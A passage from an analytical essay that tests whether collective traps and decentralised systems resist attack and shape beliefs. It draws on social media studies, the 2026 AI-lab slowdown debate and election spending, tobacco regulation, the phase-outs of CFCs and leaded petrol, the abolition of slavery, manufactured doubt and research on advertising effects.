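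The evidence for TikTok is stronger than for Instagram. In the sample, 60% of TikTok users would pay to have everyone leave, compared with 46% of Instagram users. Most of the Instagram users are therefore not in the trap, although their average valuation is slightly negative. The results also depend on the question asked. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, perhaps because a month off is more appealing than abolition.

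The sample is another weakness, as Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge. Of the active users they approached, only 57% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and people who love an app are presumably less willing to risk losing it. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% still said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57% of those who agreed. So the trap seems to be real, but the averages seem to exaggerate it. The students were also mostly women and all aged 18 to 30, so the figures may not apply to other users.

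Social media also differs from the lake because the platforms profit from the trap. They earn more when staying away becomes more unpleasant, which gives them a reason to make it so. Bursztyn and colleagues give the similar example of the iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles instead of blue ones so that everyone can see who lacks an iPhone. Technology companies can benefit from keeping things as they are without anyone there wanting teenagers to be unhappy.

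### The race between AI companies

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the same idea to companies that build AI. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard two-player version of the trap. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down and spend more time on safety, but a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. Critch had already cited the erosion of safety standards among AI companies as an example of a robust agent-agnostic process, though he added that companies in some industries have instead competed to raise their standards.

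Several people inside these companies describe their position this way. After a security breach that led OpenAI to pause its own training, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", went further, saying survival depends on coordinating to slow down, according to Axios.

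On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment.

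*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling a six-week pause "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

The closeness of the race also limits what one company can achieve by delaying. If Anthropic were two weeks ahead of its nearest rival and the rival kept its pace, a six-week delay would postpone the first dangerous system by only two weeks, because the rival would build it. If Anthropic were behind, the delay would not postpone that system at all.

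The delay still counts against the simplest version of the theory, which predicts that no company would accept the burden of a safeguard alone. Anthropic did, at least for six weeks. A delay can also be useful without slowing the whole field. Amodei's stated aim was to make Anthropic's own model safer, which the company could do even if no rival slowed down. The delay may also make a binding rule more likely. In the same essay, Amodei proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises one of them as a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

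Anthropic has said that stopping alone would not achieve much. According to a summary from Fudan University, the company reasons that a laboratory that halts while others continue falls behind without reaching its safety goals. Anthropic therefore favours a conditional pause, which would begin only if the leading laboratories in several countries took part and could verify that the others had stopped. The ten firms could also escape this way, by each signing a pledge that takes effect only when all ten have signed. A firm that refuses then gets 0 instead of 27, because the deal collapses.

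The pledge fails if a firm can sign it and then secretly not pay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit for AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just companies slowing down when they see fit.

Some outsiders doubt that the companies are in a trap. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not take Anthropic's proposal as a genuine call to slow down and thinks Amodei wants to continue at full speed. The delay required a real sacrifice, which is some evidence against that view. A better test is whether the companies support a specific law that would bind them as well as their rivals.

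Governments may be in a different position from companies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that the United States and China could fall into a security dilemma over AI. They see three dangers in a race: a rival could win it, it could lead to war, and humanity could lose control of the AI. But they judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American leaders who act as though a race is inevitable might start one, and reassurance could still prevent it.

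### How groups get out

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying people who had escaped from collective traps, and shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics for this work. Many scholars had assumed that users of a shared pasture or fishery would ruin it unless the state took control or it was divided into private property. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described communities that had looked after shared resources for centuries without either.

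One was Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, where a 1517 rule said that no villager could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. Hay was limited, so the rule capped the herd, and neighbours could easily check whether anyone broke it. An official fined violators and kept half the money, which gave him a reason to look for them. In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishermen who had been fighting over the best spots began to draw lots for them and then move along one place each day, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. Anyone who took another fisherman's place had to face his anger.

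Part of the explanation is that these people met again and again. Suppose that the ten firms face the same choice every year and that all of them stop paying permanently once anyone cheats. A firm that cheats gets 27 this year and nothing afterwards, while a firm that keeps paying gets 20 every year. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the firm thinks the arrangement has less than about a 26% chance of lasting another year. Talking also helps. In laboratory versions of the problem that Ostrom ran with James Walker and Roy Gardner, groups earned much more when the players could discuss what to do.

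Ostrom also described groups that failed, including other Turkish fisheries with too many boats and rival groups that could not agree on rules. The communities that lasted tended to have clear membership, rules that the users could change, easy ways to watch one another, and penalties that began small and increased for repeat offenders.

The AI race has some of these features. Only a few companies are at the front, and they deal with one another constantly. But training runs are harder to observe than grazing cattle. Repeated dealings also stop deterring cheating if a company thinks that whoever builds superintelligence first will stay ahead forever. That company would expect to win by cheating once, and the others would have no later chance to punish it.

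Escaping competition can also be bad for other people. Suppose the ten firms all sell the same product and the "safeguard" is a promise to keep prices high. Each firm does better by undercutting the others, so prices fall and all ten earn less than if they had kept the promise. The firms are in the same trap as before, but their customers get cheaper goods. If the firms escape by making a binding agreement, they have formed a cartel, which most countries forbid.

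Alexander acknowledges that a business usually has to please its customers to win, and that a democratic politician has to please voters. He thinks this is a large part of why capitalist democracies have done better than other systems. While winning depends on pleasing people, the competition that hurts generous employers also hurts lazy or overpriced businesses, and it has given people cheaper food, better medicines and faster computers. The danger comes when winning no longer depends on serving people well, as when a coffee grower finds a pesticide that raises the harvest but makes drinkers ill without their knowing why.

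An agreement among AI companies to slow down might prevent a disaster that none of them wants, but it would also keep new products off the market and protect the companies already in the lead. A competition authority would have to decide which of these effects mattered more.

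## Why do these systems survive attack, and what has restrained them?

The argument's third premise is that these systems have no centre. If so, opponents cannot destroy one by attacking a single part. The tobacco industry is the fullest test of this, because governments have attacked it for decades with lawsuits, taxes, advertising bans and a treaty. It is an easier target than most distributed systems because its largest companies have boards and known addresses.

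### What keeps them going

Colombian police killed the cocaine trafficker Pablo Escobar in December 1993. His cartel fell apart, a rival cartel in Cali took over much of the trade, and cocaine kept reaching buyers. Members of a market are replaceable when others can do the same job and have a reason to do it. Cigarette makers are probably replaceable too. Philip Morris International sold 13.1% of the world's cigarettes in 2023, British American Tobacco 11.8% and Japan Tobacco 11.5%, according to *Evaluating the financial case for investing in, or divesting from, tobacco investments* (Evans, Sayed and Van Walbeek, 2024). If a court closed one of these companies, the other two would have a reason to expand.

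If a tobacco company closed, other suppliers could expand because the demand would still be there. In *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026), the World Health Organization reports that over 60% of smokers in the countries it has surveyed intend to quit, but nicotine is highly addictive. About one in ten tobacco products worldwide is already illicit, so smugglers could supply some of the closed company's customers. Demand can also shrink, because counselling and medication more than double a smoker's chance of quitting, but only 31 countries have comprehensive national services that cover at least part of the cost.

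Many people earn money from a system without running it or even liking it. Hitchman, Calder and colleagues (2016), in *Small Retailers' Tobacco Sales and Profit Margins*, interviewed the owners and managers of 62 small shops in poor areas of Newcastle and London. Most had profit margins below 6% on tobacco, yet 90% considered it important to their business, mainly because smokers buy other things while they are there. 42% were interested in relying on tobacco less, but even these shopkeepers may oppose a law that would keep smokers away.

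The law also protects companies. The American constitution's guarantee of free speech covers advertising to some extent, which limits what Congress can ban. Companies can delay regulation with legal challenges, even ones that fail. Philip Morris challenged cigarette-packaging laws in Australia and Uruguay under investment treaties. It lost both cases, but they took about four and six years respectively.

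Lobbying works partly because a rule's losses can fall on a few companies while its gains are spread across many people. Suppose a rule would save 100 million customers $1 a year each and take the whole $100 million from five companies. Few customers would give up an afternoon for a dollar, but each company has $20 million a year at stake and can afford a team of lawyers. Regulatory capture occurs when the agency that supervises an industry comes to serve it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can serve them, and pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not licensed a single new major American airline since 1938. Capture can be reversed, as it was when Congress deregulated air travel in 1978 and later abolished the board.

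Companies that face strict laws in one country can also sell more in another. *Tobacco and the Escalating Global Cancer Burden* describes how the industry turned to poorer countries as smoking declined in richer ones. According to *New century*, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank pressed those countries to privatise state industries and open up to foreign investors, and tobacco companies took advantage of this.

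Lobbying, suing and entering a new country are at least the work of particular firms, which a court or legislature can identify.

### Tobacco since 1998

In the 1990s, American states sued the tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The National Association of Attorneys General's *The Master Settlement Agreement* describes how the attorneys general of 52 states and territories settled with the four largest companies in 1998. The companies agreed to pay every year for as long as they sell cigarettes in the United States. They also gave up cartoon advertising, branded merchandise and paid appearances in films, and promised not to target young people. More than 45 companies eventually joined. The settlement got round one of the industry's legal protections, because the companies cannot use the constitution to escape limits they accepted in a contract.

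American cigarette consumption fell by more than half between 1998 and 2019. Regular smoking among high-school students fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 6.0% in 2019. The association credits the settlement, which it helps to enforce, but taxes and smoke-free laws were also spreading during those years. Some teenagers had also moved to e-cigarettes. In a 2019 federal survey, more than a quarter of high-school students said they had used one in the past month.

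The settlement also gave the states a reason to want the companies to survive. The base payments, before adjustments, came to more than $204 billion through 2025, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement*. In the 2019 financial year, states took in $27.3 billion from tobacco taxes and settlements and spent $655 million, about 2.4%, on preventing tobacco use (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2020). Payments can fall if the companies that signed lose customers to companies that did not, so the states ended up protecting the signatories' market share. In 2003, an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict. Attorneys general from dozens of states asked for a smaller bond because they feared the company would miss its next payment to the states.

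The companies also adapted their marketing. Their marketing spending reached a record $15.4 billion in 2003, and much of the increase went to discounts that made cigarettes cheaper, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Spending on cigarette marketing had fallen to $8.01 billion by 2022, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *2022 Cigarette Report*, which is based on the companies' own figures. The companies sold or gave away 173.5 billion cigarettes that year, 8.8% fewer than in 2021.

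The federal government brought its own case in 1999, under a racketeering law designed for organised crime. It asked for $280 billion of the companies' past profits, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that the law did not allow this. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had defrauded the public about the dangers of smoking. According to the legal database Tobacco Control Laws, in its summary of *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*, her remedies included disbanding several of the industry's trade and research associations and making the companies publish internal documents. Cigarettes stayed on sale even though the government had destroyed some of the industry's central bodies.

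Fifteen days after the judgment, the companies asked Kessler to let them keep using terms such as "light" and "low tar" outside the United States. She refused in March 2007, according to a timeline by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. She had also ordered the companies to tell customers the truth about smoking, including on signs in shops. They fought the signs in court for 16 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws. The Justice Department's *Court Issues Order Requiring Cigarette Companies to Post Corrective Statements* announced the order that settled the dispute. The signs appeared in nearly 200,000 shops from October 2023 to June 2025, beginning 24 years after the government sued.

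The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty that took effect in 2005, has 183 parties covering more than 90% of the world's population. But it has no penalty for countries that fall behind. WHO recommends that tax make up at least 75% of the price of tobacco, and by its count only 41 countries, with 12% of the world's people, meet that level. Only 68 countries have banned all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship.

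Tobacco still kills more than 7 million people a year, including over 1.6 million non-smokers exposed to second-hand smoke. About one adult in five uses it, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *WHO tobacco trends report*. Evans and colleagues cite earlier WHO estimates of 29.3% of people aged 15 and over in 2005 and 21.7% in 2020. The number of users has fallen more slowly because the world's population grew by about a third between 2000 and 2024. Sinar Daily's *1 in 5 adults still hooked on tobacco despite global decline* puts the number of users at 1.38 billion in 2000 and 1.2 billion in 2024. Deaths also lag behind changes in use, since many of the diseases take decades to develop.

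Tobacco control has also hurt the companies. Evans and colleagues found that the combined revenue of nine large tobacco companies fell 8.3% after inflation between 2008 and 2023. All nine companies' shares outperformed their national stock markets until 2016 and have underperformed them since.

Even so, a company can make more money from fewer smokers. Philip Morris International (2026) reported that it shipped 607 billion cigarettes in 2025, 1.5% fewer than in 2024, but earned 2.5% more revenue from cigarettes and its other products that burn. Revenue per cigarette rose by about 4%, mainly because the company raised prices. Its total operating income rose by 11.1%, to $14.9 billion. *Longitudinal evaluation of the impact of standardised packaging and minimum excise tax* explains that when taxes rise, the industry protects its profits by raising the price of expensive brands by more than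 the tax and of cheap brands by less, which keeps poorer smokers buying. By 2017, the United Kingdom had responded with plain packaging, which makes it harder to present a brand as superior, and a minimum tax on each pack.

New nicotine products have also helped the tobacco industry survive. Products that don't burn tobacco brought in 41.5% of Philip Morris International's revenue in 2025, and the company shipped 794 million cans of its Zyn nicotine pouches. American smokeless tobacco makers sold $1.06 billion of tobacco-free pouches, lozenges and similar products in 2022, more than twice as much as in 2020, according to the FTC. More than 100 million people use e-cigarettes, including 15 million adolescents, by the WHO's first global estimate.

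Whether this counts as survival depends on what the system's opponents wanted to stop. Smoke causes most of the deaths, so if every smoker switched to pouches, the companies might stay rich while killing far fewer people. But the new products can addict people who would never have smoked. Edwards and Hoek (2026), in *PMI's 2025 results for cigarette shipments debunk 'smoke-free world' rhetoric*, doubt that Philip Morris International, which still ships about 1.7 billion cigarettes a day, is giving them up.

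### Three systems that governments ended

Governments have reduced smoking without ending it. They have gone further in other cases, though all of them took decades.

| | Early warning or campaign | Worldwide end | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying CFCs | 1974: chemists warn of damage to the ozone layer | 2010: production stops almost everywhere | 36 years |
| Leaded petrol for road vehicles | 1924: workers making the additive die of lead poisoning | 2021: Algeria stops selling it | 97 years |
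| Legal slavery | 1787: campaigners in London form a committee against the slave trade | 1981: Mauritania abolishes slavery | 194 years |

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would break down the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Producers disputed the science for years. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Rich countries stopped producing CFCs by 1996, and poorer ones had until 2010.

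The treaty's members agreed not to buy CFCs, or goods such as refrigerators that contained them, from countries outside it. A country that stayed out would lose export markets, which changed its incentives much as the fine did for the ten firms around the lake. Richer members also set up a fund to help poorer ones switch. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could profit from selling substitutes. In 1988 it announced it would stop making CFCs.

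CFCs were unusually easy to restrict. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the United States stood to gain far more than it would spend even if it acted alone, so it had little reason to wait for other countries. Some producers still cheated. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply, which suggests that monitoring and enforcement worked. One group of substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

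Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines run smoothly. Workers died the following year, but the companies kept selling leaded petrol. The United States began to restrict it in the 1970s. Lead ruins the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet limits on other pollutants, so carmakers now had a reason to want unleaded fuel. American sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles ended in 1996.

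The trade lasted longer in poorer countries. By the 2000s Innospec was the only major manufacturer of the lead additive left. In 2010 it pleaded guilty in American and British courts to charges that included bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia, where it was trying to keep selling the additive. The United Nations Environment Programme began a campaign in 2002 that helped the remaining countries switch to unleaded fuel, and Algeria was the last to do so, in July 2021. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

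Slavery had no single producer to persuade and no technical substitute that slave owners wanted. British campaigners organised petitions and a boycott of sugar from slave plantations. Enslaved people in what is now Haiti rose up in 1791 and won independence in 1804. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to end slavery in most of its empire. That law paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. The United States abolished slavery in 1865 after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Brazil followed in 1888.

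Slave owners relied on courts to treat people as property and on police or soldiers to catch those who escaped. This legal protection made slavery resilient, but it also meant that governments could restrain slavery by withdrawing that protection. Exploitation continued outside the law, and the International Labour Organization estimated that about 28 million people were in forced labour in 2021.

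### AI companies and the 2026 elections

The AI industry is at an earlier stage. It has large sums to spend, and the public increasingly wants regulation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that do not disclose their donors, ahead of the American elections of November 2026. Super PACs are campaign committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of the candidates. Companies have been able to fund such spending since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010.

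*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the committees spent $79 million of the money across 68 House and Senate seats. Two opposing networks did most of the spending. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

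The biggest contest between Leading the Future and Public First was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Candidates with popular views can also be replaceable, so defeating one may not stop the policy.

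Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found a week before the November vote that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the largest case, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger over data centres helped them. According to Stan, Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

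The cryptocurrency industry, whose methods the AI committees copied, had similar trouble. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its main super PAC network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. She argues that much of the network's power comes from politicians' fear of it. If so, easy victories help by making the network look stronger than it is, and expensive defeats reduce its influence even in races it never enters.

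The companies lobby whoever wins, so much of what they pay for doesn't show up in election results. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September, 61% more than in the same months of 2025. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). These sums are small for such companies. A company worth $1 trillion, roughly what investors think OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth, would recover $30 million of lobbying by averting a rule that would have lowered its value by 0.003%.

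It is too early to say what the lobbying has achieved. Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, about half of which aim to reduce harms. Public First has spent money in support of regulation, contrary to the claim by Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for safer AI, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which he made to the Project On Government Oversight. The companies disagree about what the law should require, so the industry is harder to describe as a single opponent, and legislators may find allies within it.

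### How far the premise holds

Removing one member rarely ends a system. The tobacco industry survived the disbanding of its trade associations, and the cocaine trade outlived Escobar. But an opponent can change the conditions that all the members depend on. Taxes and smoke-free laws reach every cigarette company, including any that might replace a bankrupt one. Substitutes met the demand for CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol's trade rules made it harder to profit by moving production abroad. Compensation weakened resistance from people who earned money from a system, although when Britain abolished slavery, it compensated the slave owners and not the people they had enslaved.

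CFCs, leaded petrol and legal slavery are also a biased sample, because all three ended. Fossil fuels have many producers, and for a long time they had few cheap substitutes. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Nationalism may be even harder to restrain, because it has no product to tax or replace and governments often depend on it for support.

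The claim that these systems "cannot be attacked directly" is therefore too strong for an industry that sells an identifiable product, but closer to the truth for an ideology. Even for industries, restraint has been slow. The Montreal Protocol is probably the most successful environmental treaty, and CFC production still took 36 years to end after the first warning. People could tolerate that delay because the damage to the ozone layer was gradual and largely reversible.

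## How far can they change what people think and want?

The argument's fourth premise is that these systems alter the judgement of the people who might resist them. They could do this to a smoker by changing what he believes, what he wants or what he notices. He might believe that cigarettes are harmless, he might know that they are deadly and crave one anyway, or he might seldom think about the danger because the magazines he reads never mention it. Evidence for one of these changes is not evidence for the others.

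### Manufactured doubt

The best-documented campaigns tried to change what people believed. *The science of spin* uses the term "manufactured doubt" for deliberately misrepresenting knowable facts to promote an agenda. Its examples include asbestos makers, opioid makers, and the National Football League in its response to evidence of brain injuries.

The tobacco industry provided the model. By the end of 1953, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, a public relations adviser, John Hill, convinced the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies to fund science rather than shun it. In January 1954, the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers, which reached about 43 million people. It questioned the evidence on cancer and promised to pay for impartial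 research. The research council they set up funded scientists for four decades, but in a 1989 survey only one in six of those scientists thought their work had anything to do with understanding smoking and health.

Some people inside the tobacco companies already knew of the evidence that smoking was harmful. In 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Five years later, a scientist from British American Tobacco visited leading researchers in North America and reported that all but one of them believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1972, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described its strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He thought this had worked in the courts and in politics but was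 starting to fail with the public.

Polls suggest Panzer was right about the public. In 1954, 41% of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and by 1999 the figure was 92%. The campaign may still have delayed public acceptance of the danger. In a survey that R.J. Reynolds sponsored in 1970, 68% of smokers either agreed that smoking in moderation was safe or did not know. But nobody can say how many of them would have recognized the danger without the campaign.

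Doubt works more easily in politics, because a legislator who wants to avoid a fight needs only a reason to wait. *Harmful Marketing* describes a tobacco industry programme that was supposed to help parents keep their children from smoking. The companies ran it in states that were considering limits on marketing to young people, and used it to reassure politicians that they did not need to act. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, researchers found that such programmes either had no effect on youth smoking or increased it.

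Oil companies later did something similar. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, found that 63% to 83% of the 16 temperature projections the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 were accurate. On average, they projected warming of 0.2°C per decade, the same as independent scientists did. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* found that 80% of internal documents acknowledged that humans were warming the climate, but only 12% of the company's advertorials (paid advertisements that look like newspaper articles) did so, and 81% expressed doubt. The contrast is a little less damning than it looks, because Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999 and Mobil placed many of the advertorials.

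Walker (1998) circulated the *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan*, an April 1998 draft by a group that included staff of Exxon, Chevron and the American Petroleum Institute. The plan defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science and the media reflected "balance" on the subject. It proposed $5 million for a climate data centre and $600,000, plus paid advertising, for work with journalists. It also cited a survey in which 58% of respondents became more likely to oppose the Kyoto climate treaty after hearing that some scientists doubted the evidence.

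The draft is good evidence of intent, but it does not show that anyone carried out the plan or that it would have worked. The United States never ratified the Kyoto treaty, but the Senate had already voted 95–0 in July 1997, nine months before Walker's memo, against any agreement that did not also bind developing countries. Many senators were worried about jobs and energy prices, whatever they thought of the science.

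In a 2017 experiment on how doubt affects opinion, the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues told some Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. This raised their estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. A second group also saw a real petition, supposedly from thousands of scientists, that denied the problem, and the gain disappeared. A third group, who got the same message and petition but were first warned about the petition's misleading tactics, kept about two-thirds of the gain.

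A more recent experiment used a real ExxonMobil advertisement styled as a news article. In Boston University's *Native Ads Are Shaping Climate Opinions*, the experiment's lead author, Michelle Amazeen, calls the results "causal evidence" that exposure affects belief. The University of Cambridge reports that labels helped readers recognise the piece as an advertisement, and that warnings in advance made them less susceptible to it. So manufactured doubt can change beliefs, at least for a while, and fairly simple measures can weaken its effect.

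Companies and trade associations planned and paid for these campaigns. Geoffrey Supran, in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, quoted a 1991 strategy by coal and electricity companies to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". The evidence therefore concerns organizations that can plan, and doesn't show that a market as a whole can mislead people.

### Advertising and the will

Critics of advertising usually worry less about false beliefs than about attention and self-control. *Stand Out of Our Light* (Williams, 2018) makes the best-known case. Williams, a former Google strategist turned philosopher, argues that apps and websites compete to capture our attention when they should be helping us do what we set out to do. They distract us in the short term, and over time they may weaken our ability to reflect and regulate ourselves. This makes it harder to "want what we want to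 want", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

Frankfurt argued that people want to have some desires and not others. If someone opens an app to answer one message, then scrolls for an hour and regrets it, he has acted on a desire he would prefer not to have. This can happen without an advertisement persuading him of anything, and the app's owner earns money from the hour whatever he thinks of it afterwards.

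Williams describes his book as more exploration than argument, but others have tested part of it. In an experiment published in 2022, the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some of them to use social media less for a few weeks, and these people continued to use it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Others received a tool for setting their own time limits, and cut their use even though they could have ignored the tool. The economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. These results support what Williams says about distraction. Testing his further claim, that people gradually lose the capacity to reflect, would take a study lasting years.

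In *The Problem with Personalization*, Turow (2026) describes how AI helps advertisers address each customer separately, as they have long wanted to do, by predicting what will appeal to a person and producing a message to match. Turow expects personalised news and entertainment to follow, which would leave citizens without the common facts that a democracy needs. This would change what people notice, and it could happen even if every story they saw were true.

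### Small effects on sales and votes

If advertising had great power over what people want, it should at least increase sales of groceries. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) measured its effect on sales of 288 brands of packaged goods. Companies advertise most when they already expect to sell a lot, so simply comparing sales at high and low levels of advertising would be misleading. But television stations sell as much as 80% of their advertising time well in advance, often in bulk, so the week and city in which an advertisement appears are partly due to chance. The economists used this chance variation to separate the effect of advertising from the effects of season, price and national trends.

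For the median brand, a 10% increase in advertising raised sales by about 0.14%, so doubling advertising would raise them by about 1%. For two-thirds of the brands, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Earlier reviews had found average effects several times as large, perhaps because researchers are more likely to publish striking results.

More than 80% of the brands would have made more money by advertising a little less in a given week, and only a third gained from their advertising overall. Advertising agencies may have persuaded companies to buy advertisements more successfully than they persuaded the public to buy the products. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers overspend because they rely on bad estimates, or fear for their careers if anyone shows that their campaigns lost money.

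Political advertisements do little better. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck report 59 experiments they ran during the 2016 American presidential campaign. They showed some of their 34,000 participants real campaign advertisements, 49 in all, and showed the rest a car insurance advertisement. On average, a campaign advertisement moved people's opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It shifted voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, though that shift could have been due to chance.

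A small average effect can result from large effects that cancel out, as when an attack delights one party's voters and repels the other's. The researchers looked for this and found little sign of it. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, and attacks worked about as well as praise. Participants answered within minutes of watching, when an effect should be strongest. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested online advertisements in a real election, with 1.1 million impressions, and again found a small effect. They cite earlier work showing that such effects fade quickly.

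### How small effects can matter

A shift of 0.7 percentage points would still have been enough to change who won the 2016 US presidential election. Donald Trump carried Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than 0.8 points each, and would have lost without them. Coppock notes in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that small effects could decide a close race, and that advertisements make candidates' names familiar. Both sides usually advertise, so much of the effect cancels out unless one campaign can spend far more or choose better advertisements. Hewitt et al. (2024) found that campaigns can use experiments to identify their more persuasive advertisements, which helps most if they can afford to show them widely.

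The studies also leave out some possible effects of advertising. Shapiro and colleagues allowed for effects that last up to a year, but people see advertisements from early childhood. One more week of soft-drink commercials may do nothing to an adult who has known the brand for forty years, even if she learned from those decades of commercials that a soft drink goes with a meal. An experiment that varies a few weeks of advertising can't detect this, because everyone in it grew up with similar advertising.

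Children and teenagers have fewer settled habits than adults. A 2011 review by the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses medical evidence, covered 19 studies that followed more than 29,000 young non-smokers. In 18 of them, those who were more aware of tobacco advertising, or liked it more, were more likely to start smoking later. Some may have noticed the advertisements because they were already curious about cigarettes, so the review doesn't show how much of the smoking the advertising caused. But a teenager who starts smoking may be addicted for decades, so even a brief influence from advertising can have a lasting effect.

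Advertising can also shape what journalists write. In 1992, Kenneth Warner and colleagues reported on 25 years of coverage in 99 American magazines. In any given year, a magazine without cigarette advertisements had an 11.9% chance of publishing an article on the dangers of smoking, compared with 8.3% for a magazine that carried them. Among women's magazines, the chance was 11.7% without cigarette advertisements and 5.0% with them. An editor's fear of losing an advertiser could therefore limit what readers learned about smoking, even if the advertisements did not persuade them.

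News coverage does affect what people talk about, even though professional advertisements during a presidential campaign barely changed what people thought of the candidates. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White recruited 48 American news outlets, most of them small, for an experiment they published in 2017. A few outlets at a time ran stories on an agreed subject, such as immigration or jobs, in a week that the researchers had chosen at random. Over that week, Americans across the country wrote more social media posts about the subject, and the increase equalled 63% of the number they normally wrote about it in a day.

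### National loyalty

Nationalism has advantages over advertising because a state can teach a child for ten years and later conscript him, whereas a commercial lasts thirty seconds.

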